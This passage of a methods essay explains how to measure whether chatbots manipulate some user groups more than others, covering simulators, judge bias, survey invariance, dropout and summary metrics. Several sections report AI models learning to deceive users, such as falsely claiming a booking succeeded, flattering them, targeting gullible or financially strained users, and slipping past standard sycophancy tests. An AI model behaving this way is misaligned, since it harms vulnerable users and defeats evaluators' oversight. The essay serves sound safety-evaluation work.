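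Automated detectors of manipulation did no better. Shen and colleagues ran scoring prompts from four earlier projects on all the conversations and compared the scores with the size of each belief shift. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the shifts, and only weakly (0.14). Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

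Simulated users could distort measurements of propensity too, because a model's replies depend on what the user writes. If a model manipulated simulated users twice as often as real ones, real rates of 20% and 10% for two groups would become 40% and 20%. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but the gap would double from 10 to 20 percentage points. If the inflation factor differed between the groups, the ratio would be wrong as well.

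### Why simulators exaggerate some gaps and erase others

Exaggeration and flattening can have the same cause. Suppose a simulator gives every member of a group that group's most common answer.

| People in group A who believe a claim | People in group B who believe it | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 100 points |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0 points |

In the first row, the simulated members of group A all believe the claim and those of group B all reject it. In the second row, everyone believes it. Real simulators are rarely this extreme, but selecting them for accuracy pushes them in this direction. In the first row, always giving a group's most common answer is right 55% of the time, while answering at random in the correct proportions is right only 50.5%. Borah and colleagues found a similar effect in *Belief-Sim*, where prompts that gave the models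 a group's most common survey answers produced more accurate predictions than prompts that gave the full range of answers.

Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, compared simulated political personas with human data and found that the personas varied too little within each group. In their 1,080 simulated dialogues, beliefs shifted further than in human studies. Too little variation within groups inflates the standardized differences between them, even when the gap in points is correct.

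A prompt also makes a few traits unusually prominent. A real person's reaction depends on her mood, past and friends, but the prompt may include only "72, rural, distrusts science". Choi and colleagues found that models' explanations of their answers often included trust in science and political leaning, and that public training data often linked trust in science to misinformation. They present this as exploratory evidence because it doesn't show that the training data caused the exaggeration.

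### What simulated users are still good for

Simulating users is cheaper than recruiting them. Choi and colleagues paid participants about $15,000 across three surveys, and testing a new version of a chatbot would require new participants. Simulations can also cover situations that researchers could not ethically create. Shen and colleagues, for example, avoided scenarios involving self-harm or severe coercion. Simulating a user in crisis hurts nobody, but without human data, researchers cannot check whether the simulation is realistic.

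Flemings and Annavaram describe a sensible approach that uses cheap simulations early in a system's design and human studies closer to its release. A simulation can reveal that a model makes false promises to users who say they are lonely, and the developer can fix this without knowing how many lonely people would have believed the promises. Simulations can also help evaluators choose groups to include in a human study. But simulators can understate real differences, so evaluators shouldn't leave a group out of that study just because its simulated members seemed safe.

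### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of real outcomes with a large set of predicted ones. To apply it here, researchers run an experiment on people and simulate each participant in the arm that he or she was in. They also simulate many other people from the same population, using their profiles. Then

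corrected effect = H + λ × (S_all − S_sample).

H is the effect measured in people, S_sample is the simulated effect for the same people, and S_all is the simulated effect for the large set. With λ = 1, the formula gives S_all minus the simulator's average error among the participants. A smaller λ gives the simulation less weight.

Suppose each arm of each group has 100 people and 10,000 simulated profiles. Real and simulated belief shifts both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their correlation within each arm is 0.46, the best figure from Shen and colleagues. With equal standard deviations and this many simulated profiles, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is about equal to the correlation, 0.46.

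| | Effect on older users | Effect on younger users | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulation (S_all) | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Simulated participants (S_sample) | 16 | 5 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Real participants (H) | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.46 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The large simulation gives a difference of 8 points with a very small standard error, which doesn't include the error from the simulator's mistakes. The best corrected estimate is 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 12. With λ = 1, the estimate is slightly less precise than one from the human data alone, because a simulator this inaccurate adds more noise than it removes.

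The gain from the correction depends mainly on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.46, the 200 people in each group give as much precision as about 250 would without the simulation, and at 0.9 they would give as much as about 1,000. Even 0.46 is probably optimistic, because Shen and colleagues' models were given the real conversations, including the participants' own replies, while a simulator has to generate them. Researchers should also check whether the simulator improves on simpler adjustments, such as adjusting for people's initial beliefs.

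The method requires the human participants to be a random sample of the population the profiles describe. If they are all experienced chatbot users, the correction may be wrong for everyone else. User drift can also make the simulator's error differ between arms, so the participants need simulated counterparts in both arms.

Small groups benefit least from the correction. In a group of 20 participants, 10 in each arm, it reduces the standard error of the AI's estimated effect from 8.9 points to about 7.9. Adding millions more simulated users would not reduce it further.

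Subtracting the simulator's average error across all participants from every group's result works only if the error is the same in every group. Suppose the simulator overstates the effect by 2 points for 95% of people and by 12 points for the remaining 5%. The average error is 2.5 points, so after subtracting it, the estimate for the small group is still 9.5 points too high. Partial pooling of the errors would be a compromise, but if the small group has only 20 participants, the result would depend heavily on the assumption about how much the errors vary. Recruiting more people from the small group is more reliable.

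## Does the scoring work equally well for every group?

Studying real people instead of simulated users avoids the simulator's errors, but not errors in scoring. A judge model can mis-score transcripts from one group more often than those from another, and people in different groups can interpret the same survey question differently. Either problem can make one group look more vulnerable than another when the two are equally vulnerable.

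Suppose a model manipulates in 20% of its replies to each of two groups, and the judge catches 90% of the manipulative replies in both. But the judge wrongly flags 5% of the clean replies to group A and 15% of those to group B, perhaps because the model writes more warmly to group B and the judge counts warmth as flattery.

| Per 1,000 replies | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies that the judge flags | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
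| Clean replies that the judge flags | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Reported rate | 22% | 30% |

The 8-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. False alarms matter more than misses here because clean replies are four times as common as manipulative ones. If the judge's detection rate for manipulative replies had instead been 10 points lower in one group, the false gap would have been only 2 points.

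### Correcting the reported rates

Write θ for the true rate of manipulative replies and p for the rate the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of manipulative replies that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of clean replies that it leaves alone. Flagged replies are either manipulative ones that the judge caught or clean ones that it didn't leave alone, so

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀) = (1 − q₀) + θ × (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

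Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For group B, this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags clean and manipulative replies equally often. If J and the false-alarm rate are the same in both groups, the measured gap is J times the real one, so the judge's errors can shrink a gap but not create one.

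Evaluators rarely know q₀ and q₁, so they estimate them by having people label some of the replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in those estimates. With n judged replies, and human labels for m₀ clean and m₁ manipulative ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

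Suppose the judge scores 1,000 independent replies per group, and people label another 200 per group, of which 160 are clean and 40 manipulative.

| | Reported rate (standard error) | Corrected rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 22% (1.3 points) | 20% (2.5 points) |
| Group B | 30% (1.4 points) | 20% (3.8 points) |
| Gap | 8 points (2.0 points) | 0 points (4.5 points) |

The correction removes the false gap but more than doubles the standard error of the estimated gap, so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 9 points. Running the judge on a million more replies would lower the standard error only to 3.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels.

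To save money, the evaluator might combine the labels from both groups and use one correction for everyone. The combined specificity would be 90%, and the corrected rates would be 15% and 25%, so the false gap would grow from 8 points to 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when comparing two AI models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the raw scores from two judges put it 13 and 12 points behind. Using the same correction for both models put it 33 and 22 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting simulations, correctly put it ahead but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

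Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs between the models, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than choose the most favourable correction. The same advice applies to user groups, because the formula is the same.

The labelled replies also have to be representative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can make the correction wrong, and recommends drawing the validation sample by the same random method as the main sample. If several replies come from one persona, the evaluator needs to allow for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allows for clustering in reviews of scientific papers by resampling whole papers, and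 redraws sensitivity and specificity each time.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The judge in the opening example is 94% accurate for group A and 86% accurate for group B, a difference that an overall figure of 90% would hide. Even equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the judge caught only 70% of the manipulative replies to group B but never flagged a clean one, it would be 94% accurate for both groups and still report manipulation rates of 22% for group A and 14% for group B.

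*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows this with a simulated drug trial in which annotators record harmful side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall, but one missed side effects mainly in the treatment arm and produced an estimate of 0.37, while the other missed them mainly in the control arm and produced an estimate of 1.43.

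Google DeepMind's study of manipulation shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the test. For each of eight manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues collected clear examples that two to five outside professors had labelled. The judge was right on 94.8% of these. They then collected up to 100 replies per tactic that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, a set with many borderline cases and no obviously clean ones. The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% when they compared it with lay raters on this second set.

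People also disagreed with each other about the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.046 between experts and lay raters on a small sample, and 0.15 between experts and the judge. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of manipulation, but 0.15 is still close to chance.

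Neither set is a random sample of the study's replies, so we can't use the error rates from either one in the correction. The disagreement is a more serious problem because the correction treats the human labels as the truth, so an evaluator who hired professors could get a different corrected rate from one who hired lay raters.

In the study's simulated conversations where the model only had to help the user decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies as manipulative, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 2% of the non-manipulative ones. False alarms may be more common when the model argues for one side, since forceful argument is easier to confuse with manipulation.

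The study shows how often the model used each tactic in each country but doesn't report the judge's accuracy by country. A gap between countries in these rates could therefore come from differences in the model's behaviour, the policies discussed or the judge's accuracy.

### Do judge models treat groups differently?

Researchers have mostly tested this on tasks other than manipulation. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four models hateful and harmless sentences from 421 templates, changing only which of seven groups each sentence mentioned. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95%. But two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. When the models explained these misses, they often described the hatred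 as personal dislike. Giving them a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

The models also seemed to give more false alarms for some groups, but this difference largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The difference came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for the groups that had reclaimed them. Evaluators therefore need matched texts as well as accuracy figures for each group to find out whether a judge is biased.

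Scoring accuracy can also vary with dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and found that their accuracy at matching human preferences was on average 4% lower for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English. In a small teaching demonstration, *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often at every threshold, so evaluators can't rely on a stricter or more lenient cut-off to remove such a difference.

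Comparisons between countries often involve several languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave LLM judges the same content in different languages and found inconsistent verdicts, especially in languages with little training data. Neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges performed better in European languages than in African ones.

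Repeating the scoring with the same judge won't reveal these errors. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other, and the disagreement depended on the language and style of the reply. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that report a judge's reliability only for all languages combined.

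A label can change an AI judge's verdict even when the text stays the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts, and swapped labels describing the writer or the date of writing. The models favoured texts labelled as the work of educated writers. In creative writing, swapping the labels "old" and "new" changed how often they chose the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. The models rarely mentioned the labels when explaining their choices, so reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to check for bias. These models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku generation, and newer judges may behave differently.

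### What blinding can and can't do

The simplest precaution is to hide the persona and the experimental arm from the judge, which removes the influence of labels like those Marioriyad and colleagues tested. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) cautions that a demographic profile could move a judge's predictions away from that group's real judgments as well as towards them, so describing the user to the judge may not help it assess how the reply would affect that person.

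Even with blinding, the transcript itself can reveal the user's group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that people often convey their identity through the way they write, and the model's replies may also contain phrases such as "at your age". The evaluator can hide the user's messages or delete personal details, but this may also remove the context that makes a reply manipulative. For example, "Your children will be disappointed" could be an ordinary remark to one user but a cruel appeal to guilt to another who has just said she fears being a burden.

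A swap test measures some of the remaining bias. The evaluator takes a few hundred transcripts, changes the user's age from 72 to 42 wherever it appears, and has the judge score both versions. If the judge flags 30% of the age-72 versions and 24% of the age-42 versions, the stated age is affecting its scores. The test doesn't catch errors that come from a group's topics or writing style, so the evaluator still needs human labels for each group. The human labelers shouldn't see the persona either.

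### The same question, a different meaning

Self-reports don't need a judge, but they depend on everyone understanding and using the questions in the same way. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying belief or trait tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to. When a single question lacks it, psychologists say the question shows differential item functioning.

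For example, the health survey in Google DeepMind's study asks whether people agree with "I'm very self-conscious about my health." Some readers will take "self-conscious" to mean attentive, and others will take it to mean embarrassed. Suppose we use the other questions on the scale to divide people into those who care less about their health and those who care more, and find these invented results:

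| Answers to the other questions | Group A who agree | Group B who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cares less about health | 30% | 10% |
| Cares more about health | 70% | 50% |

If half of each group cares more about their health, 50% of group A and 30% of group B will agree with the statement, even though the groups care equally. We can detect the problem by checking whether the groups still differ among people who answered the other questions similarly. An overall gap isn't enough evidence, because one group might really care more.

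A control arm removes some of these errors but not all. Suppose that, in each group,

average answer = a + b × average belief.

If group B gives answers 10 points higher than group A at every level of belief, its a is 10 points higher. This affects both arms equally and disappears when we subtract one from the other. But a difference in b remains. If the AI shifts beliefs by 10 points in both groups, and b is 1 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the measured effects are 10 and 6 points. (A judge's errors work in the same way, with the false-alarm rate in place of a and Youden's J in place of b.)

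Response styles can change either number. In some countries, people are more willing to agree with any statement, which mainly changes a. In others, people choose the ends of a scale more often, which increases b. To detect a tendency to agree with everything, researchers can include statements with opposite meanings. Akbulut and colleagues ask whether AI is positive for humanity and also whether it is a threat to humans. To check how people use the scale, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same imaginary people, such as a woman who supports a policy but has serious doubts. If one group places these people closer together on the scale, its b is probably smaller.

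Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Suppose that in the AI arm, 30% of group A and 10% of group B realize the study is about persuasion, and those who do report an extra 10 points of belief change to be helpful. If nobody in the control arm guesses, this alone makes the measured effect 0.2 × 10 = 2 points larger in group A. Researchers should ask participants in both arms what they thought the study was about. They shouldn't simply exclude those who guessed correctly, because the remaining participants in the two arms may no longer be comparable.

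### When people leave the study

Dropout causes a similar problem. Suppose each group has 300 people in each arm, half of them trusting and half wary. In the control arm, everyone finishes and 30% change their minds. Everyone in group A finishes the AI conversation too, but 100 of the 150 wary people in group B find the chatbot pushy and leave.

In the first case below, the AI raises the rate by 20 points among trusting and wary people in both groups. In the second, it raises the rate by only 10 points in group B.

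| | True rate with the AI | Rate among those who finish | True effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both cases | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Group B, equally vulnerable | 50% | 60% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Group B, less vulnerable | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 20 points |

In the first case, dropout creates a 10-point difference between equally vulnerable groups, and in the second it hides a real difference of the same size. The measured effect is too large in group B because the people who left were the least likely to change their minds.

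Unequal final numbers can be a warning sign. The finance task in Google DeepMind's study has 1,020 participants in the control arm and 1,144 and 1,145 in the two AI arms. If each participant had the same chance of entering any arm and nobody left, an imbalance this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Dropout or exclusions could explain it, but so could deliberately assigning slightly fewer people to the control arm. Similar final numbers wouldn't rule out the problem, because different kinds of people may leave each arm.

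Researchers should report how many people started and finished in every combination of group and arm. They can also calculate the most extreme results that the missing answers would allow. In the first case, 120 of the 200 people in group B who finished the AI conversation changed their minds. The true rate is 40% if none of the 100 who left would have changed their minds, and 73% if all of them would have. The AI's effect in group B could be anywhere from 10 to 43 percentage points, so this study can't show which group is more vulnerable.

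If researchers measured trust before the conversation, they can give triple weight to each wary person who stayed in group B's AI arm, since only a third of them stayed. This recovers the correct effect in both cases, as long as the wary people who left would have responded like those who stayed. It is safer to ask people who leave early for their final belief and pay them for answering.

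## What do averages over users hide?

Even when the scoring works equally well for everyone, a group's average depends on what its members talk about. Suppose a chatbot moves users' beliefs by 16 points in conversations about finance and by 4 points in those about health, regardless of the user's group.

| | Finance (16 points) | Health (4 points) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% of conversations | 20% of conversations | 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.6 points |
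| Group B | 20% of conversations | 80% of conversations | 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points |

Group A looks more than twice as vulnerable, although the same conversation would move both groups equally. A control arm doesn't help, because these figures are already effects. A direct test of the difference doesn't help either, because the average effects do differ, by 7.2 points. To learn whether the people differ in vulnerability, the evaluator has to compare the groups within each topic or give both groups the same mix of topics. With equal weight on finance and health, both averages are 10 points.

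This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups. Here the association disappears, but it would reverse if the chatbot moved group B by 18 points on finance and 6 on health. Group B would then be more affected than group A on both topics, but its average of 8.4 points would still be below group A's 13.6.

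*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether making a model less biased about one trait makes it more biased about others. The results showed no such side effect when averaged over all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts the model became significantly more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

In real chatbot use, risk varies enough by topic to affect comparisons between groups. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. This potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If the rates were 8% and 1% for every user, a group that split its conversations equally between these two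 topics would average 4.5%, while one that spent 90% of them on software would average 1.7%. A change in who uses the chatbot can create a trend over time in the same way. Sharma and colleagues saw the rate rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, and they list a change in who gives ratings as one possible cause.

The average is correct if group A really asks about finance that often. Its members are then more affected per conversation, and the developer could help them most by fixing the financial advice. But the average doesn't show that they are easier to sway. In experiments, researchers can prevent this problem by assigning topics in the same proportions to every group. It can still arise if participants choose their own topic, as they partly did in the health task of Akbulut and colleagues.

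### Traits that go together

Groups can also differ in their average effect because they contain different mixes of people. Suppose a chatbot's effect depends only on experience, and is 12 points for people new to chatbots and 4 points for everyone else. If 75% of older people and 25% of younger people are new to chatbots, the average effect is 10 points for older people and 6 points for younger people. Older people are more affected on average because more of them are new to chatbots, not because of their age.

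Researchers can randomly assign the AI, but not users' ages. *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) uses "causal moderation" to mean that changing a trait would change a treatment's effect, and shows that conventional methods don't reliably estimate this change when the trait isn't randomized. Education and income raise the same difficulty, since both tend to vary with age.

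Analysts often respond by adjusting for the other traits. In the example, comparing older and younger people with the same experience reduces the gap from 4 points to zero. Whether that is the right answer depends on the question:

- **Which users need protection?** If a developer knows users' ages but not their experience, the unadjusted gap of 4 points is the relevant figure. The adjusted gap of zero would wrongly suggest that older users need no extra protection.
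- **Would more experience protect people?** Comparing new and experienced users of the same age is a start, but people who avoid chatbots may differ in other ways. A better test would give a random half of the new users some practice with chatbots before the experiment.
- **Does age itself make people easier to sway?** Adjusting for schooling may help. But if people have little experience with chatbots because they retired before their workplaces adopted them, inexperience is one of the ways in which age matters, and adjusting for it removes part of the answer.

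Analysts shouldn't adjust for anything measured after the conversation, such as trust in the chatbot. If manipulation works by raising trust, comparing only people who ended with equal trust can hide the effect.

The recruitment platform can also change the result. Suppose an online platform attracts all kinds of younger people, but only older people who already use chatbots. In the example, the measured effect would be 4 points for older participants and 6 points for younger ones, so the younger group would look more vulnerable. Weighting the sample to match the population's ages wouldn't help, because the sample contains no older people who are new to chatbots.

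### When training targets a few users

An average can also look reassuring while a small minority suffers serious harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers then trained it towards the top sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth. They built four settings:

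| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to drink, gamble or steal | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
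| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

At first, every user rewarded harmful replies. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

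When half the users were gameable, the model learned to target them without being told who was gullible, even if the only difference in their descriptions was whether they liked red or blue. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. An evaluator who compares only age, gender and education could easily miss such targeting.

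Standard tests also missed the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Training often barely changed the scores, and when 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead.

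These experiments show that targeting can arise, but not how often it does, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed settings in which harmful replies were rewarded. Some evidence suggests that real users' ratings can also favour harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Behavioural tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it but began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company doesn't say whether some users were affected more than others.

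### Later work on targeting

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings where half the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. This gap tended to be smaller for larger models in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap), but larger for them in advice and politics (0.81 and 0.72).

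Part of the reason seems to be how the model learned that a user was vulnerable. The therapy prompts said so directly, while in the other settings the model had to infer it from the user's writing. Larger models seem better at following an explicit warning, but also better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked didn't predict the gap. The models they tested were small and mostly from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

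Models can also target vulnerable users without being trained to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not normally recommend. Some customers wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", while matched customers wrote that money was not an issue. For each group, the study measured how much the instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to choose the option. It then subtracted the increase for the matched customers from the increase for those short of money, which gives a difference in effects on the model's behaviour.

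Across nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for customers under financial strain and 6.7 for those in emotional distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, and there was no clear difference for those with nobody to talk to. Averaging the four situations would give roughly 3 points, which hides both the much larger difference for financial strain and the negative one for customers who didn't understand the subject.

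### How easily a sample misses the harm

Suppose a model manipulates 2% of users in half their conversations and everyone else in 0.5% of theirs. The average rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. A model that manipulated every user in 1.5% of their conversations would have the same average.

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. With one conversation per user, the evaluator sees no manipulation in 22% of samples of this size. To estimate the rate among vulnerable users to within 10 percentage points, she needs about 96 of them, so she would have to recruit about 4,800 people at random unless she can oversample vulnerable users.

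A researcher who doesn't know which trait makes users vulnerable can test each user in several conversations with the model. Repeated conversations add little precision to an average, but they help to find unusual users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and she tests each user in ten conversations and flags anyone whom the model manipulates at least three times. She should flag about 19 of the 20 vulnerable users and almost none of the other 980, if each user's conversations are independent and each user's vulnerability is stable.

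Simulated users may not include the vulnerable type at all. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to answer helpfully have trouble imitating incapacity, so a confused user may be hard to simulate.

Finding individuals is harder when the outcome is a change in what people do, because researchers see each person either with the AI or without it. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a treatment with an average effect of zero can still harm many people. If 30% of people make a bad choice both with and without the AI, it may have changed nobody's choice, or it may have led 30% of people into a bad choice and kept another 30% from making one. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, but dividing the sample into groups can narrow the range of how many people the AI could have harmed. If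 the rate rises from 30% to 70% among lonely people, who are a tenth of the sample, the AI must have harmed at least 40% of them, or 4% of all participants (ignoring sampling error).

*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) tests for varying effects by comparing how widely outcomes spread in each arm. This works poorly when only a small minority is affected. If the AI moves 2% of people by 40 points and has no effect on the rest, a standard deviation of 20 points typically grows only to about 20.8. Detecting that increase reliably would take more than 5,000 people per arm.

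### What each summary rewards

A developer who has to improve one number will look for the easiest way to improve it. The table starts with the model that manipulates 2% of users half the time and everyone else 0.5% of the time, then shows three possible changes to it.

| | Average over all users | Average with equal weight for the two groups | Worst group | Share of users manipulated over 10% of the time |
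|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 25.3% | 50% | 2% |
| Rate for ordinary users falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 1.1% | 25.1% | 50% | 2% |
| Rate for vulnerable users falls from 50% to 40% | 1.3% | 20.3% | 40% | 2% |
| Everyone's rate becomes 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0% |

The population-weighted average falls most under the change that prevents the most manipulation in total, and here that change does nothing for vulnerable users. The average also depends on whether the evaluator counts users or conversations. If vulnerable users talk to the model five times as often as others, the original average is 1.5% per user but 5.1% per conversation.

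When each group has equal weight, progress in a small group counts as much as the same progress in a large one. *MixDPO* (2026) used this kind of average to examine how well a model matched the preferences of people with different levels of education. The model matched the smaller education groups less well, which an average over all comparisons partly hid. But the equal-weight average depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If she splits the ordinary users into nine age bands, it falls from 25.3% to 5.5% for the original model, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

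The worst-group rate doesn't improve when a developer helps users in other groups, and chance inflates it when there are many groups. It also misses vulnerable people whom the group labels don't separate from other users. If the vulnerable 2% are spread evenly across age bands, every band, including the worst, has a rate of 1.5%.

The share of users above a threshold needs no group labels, but it does need enough conversations per user to estimate individual rates. It rewards a developer for moving people from just above the threshold to just below it, and gives no credit for reducing a rate from 50% to 11%. A small share can also be a large number of people. Platformer, reporting on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), noted that the 0.15% of users who express suicidal intent in a given week amount to 1.2 million people. (That figure describes the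 users' state, not harm caused by the chatbot.)

The last change looks good on every summary except the population-weighted average, but it makes manipulation six times as common overall. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting equal-weight and worst-group results alongside the population score. In this example, the population-weighted average and the worst-group rate are enough to distinguish the three changes, because only the cut from 50% to 40% for vulnerable users improves both.

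## What have large human studies found about who is easier to persuade?

Experiments with thousands of participants can show whether broad groups differ, although averages can hide a few vulnerable people. Most of these experiments measure political opinions and treat differences between people as a secondary question. Their clearest finding is that people's response to the AI depends on what they thought beforehand. They provide surprisingly little published evidence on age or education.

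### The largest experiment

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with the AI's position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards that position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

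Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had information on age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, and some versions of the AI used it to tailor their arguments. But none of the study's 170 supplementary tables breaks down the AI's effect by any of these traits. The closest the researchers came was a check that weighted the sample to match the UK census on age, sex and education, which gave practically the same results.

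That check could easily miss a real difference between groups. Suppose people over 60 make up 15% of a sample but 30% of the population, and the AI moves them by 14 points and everyone else by 9. Weighting the sample to match the population would raise the average effect only from 9.75 to 10.5 points, even though the AI moves older people more than one and a half times as far as everyone else.

The data could support a much better test. In the first experiment, GPT-4o had an effect of 8.4 points with a standard error of 0.26. The difference between its effects on two equal halves of the sample would have twice that standard error, 0.52, so the test would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.5 points.

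The researchers do report one split, by initial opinion. People who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved by 15.2 points. If they made up half the sample, everyone else moved by 3.6 points. Part of this gap may be a ceiling effect, because people who already agreed had less room to move. The split also doesn't identify a group of users to protect, because the same person may disagree with the AI about rail fares and agree with it about housing.

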